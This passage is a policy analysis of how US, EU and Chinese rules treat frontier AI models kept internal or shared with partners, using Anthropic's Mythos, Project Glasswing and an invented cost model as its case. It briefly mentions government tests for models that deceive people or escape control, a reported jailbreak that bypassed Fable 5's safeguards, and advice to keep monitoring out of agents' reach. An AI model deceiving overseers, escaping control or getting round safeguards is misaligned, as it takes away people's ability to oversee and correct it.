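Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger sanction in September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department would try to break the systems' safeguards and look for signs that the systems might deceive people or escape control. No one could deploy such a system without complying with the programme. The bill defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer".

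This ban would not apply to a developer that kept its model internal. But the bill would separately require anyone who builds or owns such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. This requirement could begin with preparations for a training run. The fine for violating the ban or this requirement would be at least $1 million a day. As written, the bill would give the government much more access to an unreleased model than SB 53 does.

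The two parts create different incentives. The bill requires companies to participate in testing but does not set a passing score, so a company that cooperated could still use a model internally or release it after a bad result. The ban mainly punishes refusal to take part, and a company that refused would owe the daily fine whether or not it released the model.

The word "custody" also poorly fits how companies sell AI. Most customers use a model over the internet while it runs on computers the developer controls. The phrase "otherwise provide access" suggests that the senators meant to include online services, but a very literal reading might exempt most commercial AI from the ban because the system never leaves the developer's custody. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no exception for outside evaluators, so a developer that had not complied could not legally lend them the system.

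### Voluntary federal arrangements

The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary measures for frontier developers, apart from its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. After an order in June, it drew up a framework in August that it has not published. The framework provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a release, with reported limits on staff access. A developer that intends to keep a model internal has no release to submit for review. If the limits apply to the developer's own employees, they would restrict internal use of models planned for release but not of models the developer plans to withhold.

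The White House Accord is less closely tied to release. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Internal controls, meaning a company's procedures for managing its own conduct, could include rules for models that only its staff use, and an auditor could examine those rules before a launch.

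The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form the teams and hire the auditors, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards exist. Whether the Accord covers internal use in any detail will depend on those standards. Even if it does, a company that breaks a voluntary commitment does not face the civil penalties it would under a state law.

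On 16 October three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents before release, while developers train or test advanced agents. Lau and colleagues report that the agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. The same precautions would make sense for agents that do real work inside a company, but the document is about training and testing.

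### The FRONTIER Act

The most complete federal proposal for internal use is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill adopts California's definition of "deploy", including the exception for development and evaluation, and requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a model. A developer that shares a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can delay publication, but must give the report to the Commerce Department by the time it shares the model.

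The bill's sponsors also removed the word "extensively". A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally at all, so the company could not avoid the review by calling its use limited. The developer would also have to send the department a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, which California does not require.

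Two further provisions go beyond SB 53. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, with a report at least every six months. The bill expressly extends this requirement to internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover later models that the company trained largely on the restricted model's outputs.

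A developer with no sales would still avoid much of this, because the bill counts a developer as large only if it had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The revenue threshold is far below California's. The emergency powers would apply even to a developer with no sales, since they cover every frontier developer.

The bill could also weaken state law before its own duties begin. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The bill does not delay this bar, but it would give large developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. If a court applied the bar to SB 53, developers could go months without a binding framework for internal use. California could argue that its obligations are not new, because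 they were in force before the federal act.

Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would also override SB 53. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the section on state law and reconsider the risk thresholds.

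None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues find it unclear what form AI legislation will now take (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

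The table compares these laws and bills with those of China and the EU as of early December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Duties at release | Duties for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Offering a service to the mainland public | Responsibility for content and labelling; security assessment and filing for services that could shape opinion | None under these measures; separate ethics rules cover some research |
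| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the Union market | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk; Model Report under the Code | Probably the same legal duties if the use is essential to a service or affects people's rights; otherwise disputed |
| California, SB 53 | Making a model available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate it | Public transparency report | Large developers: framework, review before extensive use, quarterly confidential summaries. All frontier developers: incident reports |
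| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Making a model available to a third party | Public disclosures similar to California's | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from 1 January 2027) | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Public transparency report | Yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028, whether or not they release a model |
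| Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Providing access outside the developer's custody | Ban on deployment unless the developer complies with federal testing | Participation in testing; code, data and weights on request |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Making a model available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate it | Public report, which the developer can delay for some confidential deployments | Large developers: framework, quarterly summaries and audits. Largest developers: outside verification. All frontier developers: incident reports and emergency orders |

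## Sharing a model only with selected partners

Under California's law, a developer that shares a frontier model with a few chosen organisations has deployed it, unless those organisations mainly help to develop or evaluate it. Under EU law, whether such sharing counts as release depends on whether anyone receives the model for use in the Union. China's 2023 rules leave the question open. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of these definitions because Anthropic let more and more outsiders use it during 2026 without putting it on general sale.

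### From internal use to Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), signs of very strong abilities during training had worried the company enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. Anthropic wanted to be confident that the model would not damage its internal systems.

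Internal use did not count as deployment in California because it gave no third party the model. But SB 53's duties for internal use already applied, including the review before extensive use. The system card refers to "widespread internal use", which could hardly be less than "extensive". The card also covers tests under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with SB 53, so the company apparently accepted that the law covered Mythos. In the EU, staff use alone would probably not have counted as placing the model on the market.

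Project Glasswing is a programme in which outside organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. When Anthropic announced the project on 7 April, it said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their access probably began in March. A critical forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, quotes this statement.

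Whether Anthropic had deployed Mythos in California by then depends on the primary purpose of the early access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Mythos, describes a release to "a small set of external customers" through a "limited research access program". California exempts access for evaluating the model, which "research access" suggests, but a customer that scans its own code for security holes is testing its own software. The early access was therefore probably deployment. If so, the transparency report was due when the first partner received the model, some weeks before Anthropic published its system card on 7 April. Anthropic could answer that the partners spent those weeks mainly finding out what Mythos could do. No official is known to have raised the point. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm CMS in *Mythos, Project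 Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access to the model. The system card, at more than 240 pages, was the first the company had published for a model that was not generally available.

The answer under EU law is less certain for that date. The recipients were mainly American companies, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Supplying Mythos to a bank for use in New York does not place it on the Union market, but letting the bank's Frankfurt office use it probably would. The answer depends on whether the partners' terms allowed use in Europe. CMS suggests that Anthropic could also rely on the AI Act's exclusion for testing a model before it reaches the market. That argument has the same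 weakness as the Californian one, since the partners were doing real security work.

### The dispute over "public deployment"

Anthropic also has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day Mythos became available to staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to publish a discussion of a new model's risks in two situations:

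- when it "publicly deploys" a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report;
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

The policy does not define public deployment, and it has no separate category for a model that only partners can use.

Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos on 7 April. The forum post argues that this was probably too late, because the launch partners' access already counted as public deployment. Its main evidence is that Anthropic cites the rule on more capable models in the system card, then describes Mythos as significantly more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic seems to have thought that Glasswing triggered the rule. The critic sees no principled definition of public deployment that would include the 40 later organisations but not the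 launch partners. If anything, the launch partners mattered more, because a misaligned model inside those companies could affect much of the internet.

A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the general public can use the model. On this reading, the rule did not apply to Mythos, and Anthropic published its discussion voluntarily. The passage in the system card might have come from an earlier card, or from a draft written when the company still planned a general release. The critic answered that the policy would then not cover partner access. Another commenter was impatient with the defence and thought that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it did not want to be held to them.

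The ordinary meaning of "publicly" supports the first commenter, but Anthropic's wording supports the critic. The system card paraphrases the rule as applying when "we release a model", and the risk update uses "released" to describe the early access. Neither reading makes 7 April the first day of public deployment, unless a deployment becomes public once enough partners have access.

The critic was less sure about the 30-day rule. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after internal use began, but the 30 days run from the company's own determination. The policy sets no date for making one, so a company can postpone the deadline by delaying its determination. The risk update puts the risk from Mythos's autonomous actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is unclear whether that increase is significant enough to meet the rule's test.

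Anthropic is not known to have answered the post publicly, but it has since changed the policy. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.3, of 26 May, as refining its approach to updates on individual models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in a system card. The policy still does not define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for the determination. Its rule for internal models now covers only risks from misalignment and automated AI research. If partner access does not count as public deployment, a partner-only model whose main danger was helping to make biological weapons might trigger neither rule.

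Breaching this policy would not automatically violate California's SB 53, because Anthropic uses a separate framework to comply with that law. The company has promised to have an outside reviewer check its compliance with the policy about once a year, and a reviewer could decide what "public deployment" meant in March.

### The EU's requests for access

The European Commission spent weeks asking for access to Mythos without success. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model.

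Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August, the Commission could only ask for access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Regnier said the Commission would then make sure it received access if needed. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August. She also hoped the company would honour the Code of Practice if it released Mythos to the general public. That remark suggests the AI Office did not think partner access had placed the model on the Union market, although a comment at a hearing is weak evidence of a legal position.

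Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask again for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe reported that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

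On 2 June 2026, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the roughly 50 that already had access to Mythos (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The expansion made no difference in California, where one third party is enough. In the EU, it made it more likely that Mythos had been placed on the market, because any new partner that used the model for its business in the Union would probably be enough. Supplying the model to ENISA is a harder case, because the supply must be part of a commercial activity and an agency that only tests a model is not an ordinary customer.

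### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the export controls

In June Anthropic launched two related models, Fable 5 for general release and Mythos 5 for approved partners. Filters called classifiers detect requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the public therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's performance on cybersecurity, while partners get the strongest cyber model the company had evaluated by then.

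Under EU law, the launch of Fable 5 probably mattered more than ENISA's access. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from the same pre-training run, as seems likely, the Commission would count them as one model. In that case, selling Fable 5 in Europe placed that model on the Union market, and Anthropic has to assess the risks of the restricted version too.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could expose its cybersecurity abilities, and the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. The company shut off both models for all customers. Some early testers, including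 Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but the order cut off ENISA, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

The order did not depend on release. It restricted what some employees could do with their own company's models, which California's transparency report does not cover. But the government acted because Amazon, an outside company, had found a flaw in a model it could use. If Anthropic had kept both models internal, Amazon would have had nothing to report. A developer that withholds a model may avoid this kind of intervention in practice, even though the legal power covers internal use.

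In late June, Anthropic received permission to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The interruption did not undo any earlier release under Californian or EU law.

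ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after the Glasswing announcement, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Access was still limited to approved partners. ENISA did not have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" for the access and did not mention the Commission's enforcement powers, which had begun five weeks earlier.

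The table gives the most likely answer at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Deployed in California? | Placed on the EU market? | "Publicly deployed" under Anthropic's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | No | Probably not | No |
| Probably March | Launch partners | Probably, unless they were mainly evaluating it | Only if partners used it in the EU | Disputed |
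| 7 April | Over 40 more organisations | Yes | Only if partners used it in the EU | Disputed, but Anthropic cited the rule |
| 2 June | About 150 more invited organisations | Yes | More likely | Disputed |
| June launch of Mythos 5 | Approved partners, with Fable 5 on general release | Yes | Probably, if the two share a pre-training run | Fable 5, yes; Mythos 5, disputed |
| September | ENISA as well | Yes | Probably, for the same reason | Disputed for Mythos 5 |

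### Leaving out one region

A developer can also release a model everywhere except one region. If it leaves out the EU, it avoids the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including those to evaluate the model, report incidents and summarize the training data. It also doesn't have to send the Commission a Model Report under the Code of Practice.

Refusing customers in a jurisdiction works only against laws that define release by territory. California's definition of deployment does not mention where the third party is, so a San Francisco developer that refused Californian customers would still deploy its model by selling it to a company in Texas. It would have to publish the same transparency report, and its duties for internal use would not change. China's 2023 rules, like the EU's, are territorial, because they cover services to the public in mainland China.

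Blocking European users may not remove every connection with the EU. CMS considers a model that nobody in the EU could use but that someone elsewhere used to hack European software. The developer would have a good argument that the Act did not impose its duties for models, since its provision on output used in the Union covers only systems. CMS thinks the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk. The designation would have little effect by itself, because the provider's duties would still depend on placing the model on the market.

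A model can still affect a region that its developer excludes. Schaefer reports that European banks were among those most alarmed by Mythos, because it could quickly expose flaws in the ageing software that much of the finance sector relies on. Unlike large American banks, they also had no access to the model to test their own defences. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was calmer. He told the European Parliament that companies were already successfully fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. The White House opposed wider access, so Europe's exclusion does not show that Anthropic was avoiding the AI Act.

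### Selling a weaker version

When a developer sells a weaker version of a model that it keeps internal, its remaining duties depend on how it made the weaker version. The simplest way is to add filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that does this in the EU must keep assessing the stronger version too. In California, the developer must publish a report on the version it sells, and on the stronger version only if a third party can use it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the stronger version, to partners, so it had to publish a report on that model too.

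Distillation, or training a small model on a larger model's answers, could remove more duties. A developer might use a very large model only internally and sell a small model distilled from it. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts a model's own training and later fine-tuning, but the definition does not mention the computation used to train the larger model. The small model might therefore fall below the threshold, and the developer would then owe no transparency report on either model. A large developer would still have to cover the internal model in its safety framework and send the state its confidential risk summaries.

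The EU is better placed to deal with this. A small model might also fall below the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but the Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. The Commission could also argue, with less certainty, that the two models count as one.

A company can also sell a weaker model that it did not derive from the stronger one. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos. Under version 3.4, Anthropic does not need a new risk analysis for a public model that is no more capable than one it has already analysed publicly. This is reasonable when the earlier analysis covers the relevant dangers, and Anthropic published evaluations of Opus 4.8 anyway. A developer that had told the public nothing about its stronger model could not skip the new analysis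 on the same grounds.

### How far partner access avoids the rules

Partner access is mostly a poor way to avoid the American rules. In California it triggers the same transparency report as general release, so a developer that shares a model with 50 companies gives up most of its possible sales and saves almost no legal work. New York's law will have a similar trigger from January 2027. The main way to avoid these triggers is to describe the partners as evaluators, but that description becomes less believable the longer they use the model for their own business.

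A developer that shares a model only with selected partners can keep it outside the AI Act if they use it only outside the EU. Limiting access to a few partners adds no protection, because selling the model to everyone outside the EU would have the same effect. Once the developer sells a version from the same pre-training run in the EU, the partners' model probably comes under the Act too.

The ambiguity matters more for voluntary policies, which the company interprets itself, and perhaps in China. A developer that mainly wanted to avoid release duties would do better to keep its strongest model entirely in-house and sell a distilled version.

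## When withholding a model pays

A developer that keeps its best model in-house gives up whatever customers would have paid for it. Rules triggered by release can lead a developer to withhold a model only if withholding already has large benefits or the duties at release are very costly.

### Automating research and denying rivals a tool

Stix and colleagues give two reasons why a company might keep its most advanced systems to itself. The first is that these systems could automate the work of the company's AI researchers, who are its scarcest and most valuable staff. A company with hundreds of researchers might one day run systems that do the work of tens of millions, and its sales revenue could then "quickly pale" beside the value of internal use. The second reason is competition. If the first company to build human-level general AI takes most of the market, a company trying to get there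 first has good reason not to sell its best systems to competitors.

A model's value for internal research does not by itself explain withholding it, because a company can use a model for its own research while also selling it, as Anthropic does with Claude. A company has a reason to withhold only if it would lose something by releasing the model. The main candidate is exclusive use, since a research tool gives a company a lead only while its rivals lack one as good.

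*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an online essay, illustrates this by imagining that Anthropic has the better coding model and Google DeepMind the better scientific one. Anthropic could overtake DeepMind in science by using its coding model to build a new scientific model. If DeepMind's engineers can use the same coding model, Anthropic loses that advantage, and DeepMind may build the better scientific model because it has better scientific data. Google already withholds a tool of this kind. Delaney and Acharya describe "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that the company trained on its own data and offers only to its engineers.

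Competitors use released models, both as tools and to train their own models. According to the same essay, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the GPT-5 launch. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic responded by blocking the users rather than withdrawing the product, so it presumably thought its sales were worth more than the help it was giving rivals.

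Exclusive use of a model can also be profitable outside AI research. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, a forum post, argues that a company may earn more by keeping a model to itself, partly because it doesn't have to share the proceeds with a customer. The post's examples are work with trading firms and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could help Anthropic discover drugs. Trading is the clearest case, since a price prediction loses its value once everyone else can buy it.

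Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* applies similar reasoning to software. It argues that a developer with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup, while one that is level with several competitors should sell products built on its models. A developer with a narrow lead might do best to keep its top model private and use it to build products that nobody with an older model can match. The newsletter concedes that this may seem unlikely and would probably destroy the developer's revenue from selling model access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

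### Revenue, investors and staff

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous twelve months. Only part of this revenue depends on selling the best model, because many customers would settle for the second best.

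*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the same quarter, after growing by about 144% in the previous one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its competitors', though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. If he is right, a company that sold only its second-best model would soon grow more slowly.

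Anthropic has also committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and it will need growing sales for many years to cover that. This does not force it to release any particular model, because it can withhold one and still sell the others. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. That would have covered about eight such quarters with no revenue.

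Investors may be less patient with a company that withholds a model. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 17 November 2026, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI then released a more powerful chatbot, analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

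However, shareholders could not force a release, because a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and some shareholders may not want one. Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who believed this would care more about the company's research lead than about one quarter's sales. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) called the stance unusual for a company preparing to go public but said it could benefit the company in the long run.

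Staff have mixed interests too. Those paid partly in shares gain when sales raise the company's value. But many doubt that future models will be safe to release, and 1,400 people at frontier developers have signed a letter saying that society may need the option to buy time. Withholding a model and using it to speed up research would satisfy neither the staff who hold shares nor those who want a slower pace.

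### A model of the decision

A developer that withholds its best model can usually keep selling others. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), but it went on selling other models. The developer therefore gives up only the extra profit, P, that it would have made from releasing its best model instead of the next best. Let S be the loss from release helping rivals, including any lead in research or products that the developer would give away.

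Without any law, release pays when P is greater than S. A legal duty can reduce the net gain, P − S, in two ways. A review takes time and may end in refusal, so the developer can expect only a share of the gain, f. Applying for the review also has a cost, F, which covers extra tests, disclosure and any research the company loses because its staff cannot use the model freely in the meantime. Release then pays when

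f × (P − S) > F

F includes only costs that the developer would avoid by withholding the model. It excludes the cost of the safety framework that California requires for all of a large developer's frontier models, and the cost of tests the developer would have run anyway.

Under a disclosure rule, the developer must publish information but chooses its own release date, so f is 1. Under a licence, it must wait for an official's permission. Suppose a model would lead the market for ten months, the review takes five months, and officials refuse one application in five. The developer then has an 80% chance of getting half the net gain, so f is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

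The figures in this table are invented. P is $6 billion throughout, and F is $10 million for the disclosure rule and $300 million for the licence.

| Rule | Rivals gain a lot (S = $5.5 billion) | Rivals gain little (S = $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Gain of $500 million: release | Gain of $5 billion: release |
| Disclosure (f = 1) | 500 − 10 = gain of $490 million: release | 5,000 − 10 = gain of $4.99 billion: release |
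| Licence (f = 0.4) | 0.4 × 500 − 300 = loss of $100 million: withhold | 0.4 × 5,000 − 300 = gain of $1.7 billion: release |

The licence changes the decision in only one of the two cases. A rule makes a developer withhold a model it would otherwise have released only if the net gain is positive but smaller than F divided by f. That limit is $10 million for the disclosure rule and $750 million for the licence. With P at $6 billion, the licence changes the decision when S is between $5.25 billion and $6 billion, and the disclosure rule does so only when S is between $5.99 billion and $6 billion. If S is above $6 billion, the developer withholds the model with or without either rule.

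Light duties will therefore rarely lead a developer to withhold a model, and heavy ones will do so mainly when release was already barely worthwhile. A company's protests are a poor guide to whether it would withhold. When S is $1 billion, the licence cuts the developer's expected gain by $3.3 billion, so it would lobby hard against the law but still apply for the licence.

The details of the licence matter in the close case. If officials decided faster and f rose to 0.8, release would bring a gain of $100 million. The gain would be the same if f stayed at 0.4 but letting staff keep using the model during the review cut F to $100 million. A review that runs alongside the company's own testing may cause little delay. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, longer than the five-month review in the example.

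### Disclosure rules and licences in practice

The transparency report requirements in California, New York and Illinois are disclosure rules, so they mainly raise F. The EU's AI Act requires more work, but it also mainly raises F, because a developer does not need permission to release a model. Among the laws in force, China's security assessment and filing requirements are the closest to a licence. The voluntary federal review in the United States lasts up to 30 days. For a model with a ten-month lead, a full month's delay would still leave f at about 0.9, and F would have to exceed $450 million to change the decision in the close case.

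The US government's less formal interventions are harder to fit into the formula, because a company cannot estimate f in advance. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, and OpenAI decided to release it in stages. Earlier that month, the government did not explain in any detail the security concern behind its export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that government control over access was "hugely bearish" for investors, who might value companies less if their best products faced delays.

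A developer that expected more such orders might treat f as low even though no law required a licence. Release would then look less attractive, although such orders can also restrict internal use.

### Fines beside revenues

Most of the fines in the new American state laws are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Its third-quarter revenue averages about $184 million a day. At that rate, the company earns California's maximum of $1 million per violation in about eight minutes, and Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in under half an hour. The Senate's proposed Risk Evaluation Act has a minimum fine of $1 million a day, about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue.

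The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. If Anthropic earned at its third-quarter rate for a full year, its turnover would be about $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. A developer unsure how to comply might allow for a 5% chance of that fine, which would add $100 million to F. The developer could avoid that cost by not releasing the model in Europe.

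A law-abiding company pays to comply instead of paying the fine, and complying with disclosure rules probably costs little too. Even the hypothetical $10 million in the example is less than an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue. A company willing to break the law would also have little reason to withhold a model. In California, it could release the model without filing the report and risk a $1 million fine, far less than the $500 million gain it would give up by withholding. It would also risk its reputation and further penalties.

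### How a fast takeoff would raise S

In a fast takeoff, AI systems would improve their successors so quickly that years of progress would take months. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* explains why this would make release more dangerous to the leading company. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, which it then releases. A competitor could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and might take the lead without paying for any of the earlier research.

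According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

In the invented example, a takeoff could raise S from $1 billion to $5.5 billion, and a licence requirement would then be enough to make the developer withhold the model. If S rose above $6 billion, the developer would withhold it even with no law. Release-triggered duties would thus matter most during the limited period when the help to rivals was large but still smaller than the profit from sales.

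The other quantities would change too. The company would lose more from each week of restricted staff use, which would raise F, and f would fall because a five-month review could outlast a model's lead. P might rise, since customers would pay more for a much better model and the company could spend the money on chips. Whether S rose more than P would depend largely on how much progress a rival could make with the released model. If progress depended mainly on having enough chips to run experiments, a rival with few chips would gain less than in Whitfill's example.

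### Objections to the model

A developer can reduce S without withholding anything. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. A developer can also drop suspicious customers. Customers that Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, but most of these customers may not be rivals, so shutting out only the rivals should cost much less.

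Such defences make it harder to train on a model's answers, but they may not stop a competitor's engineers from using the model for ordinary coding under another name. Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown that OpenAI could legally or technically prevent a released GPT-8 from helping competitors. Whitfill expects companies to use their best models internally and release much weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or products made with AI. They could also limit how much any customer can use a model. A costly licence might therefore lead a developer to sell a weaker version instead of withholding the model completely.

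A more serious problem is that internal use and sales compete for the same chips. The value of internal use cancels out only if a company has enough computing power for both. Anthropic does not always have enough. EconoTimes reports that the company buys expensive short-term capacity when demand or research needs exceed its long-term supply. It spent $5 billion on such capacity in the third quarter. If a popular new model took chips away from research, P would have to be smaller to reflect the lost research. The company could raise the price or cap the volume of sales, so a shortage of chips is a stronger reason to ration a model than to withhold it.

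The formula also assumes that a review reduces P and S by the same proportion. It may reduce P more, because customers could sign long contracts with competitors during the delay while the model remained just as useful to rival researchers. If the developer kept only 40% of P but still suffered 50% of S, release in the close case would lose $350 million even before the cost of applying. With S at $1 billion, release would still gain $1.6 billion after the $300 million cost of applying. A review could also reduce S more than P, since rivals may build comparable tools during the delay and gain less from the model when it is released.

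Disclosure takes staff time, and it might also weaken a developer's competitive position. Stix and colleagues argue that secrecy can be an advantage in a race. Competitors can learn what is possible from a report on what a new model can do. The large developers were already publishing system cards before any state required them, which suggests that they could accept this disadvantage for ordinary products. They might feel differently about a model whose main use was to automate their own research.

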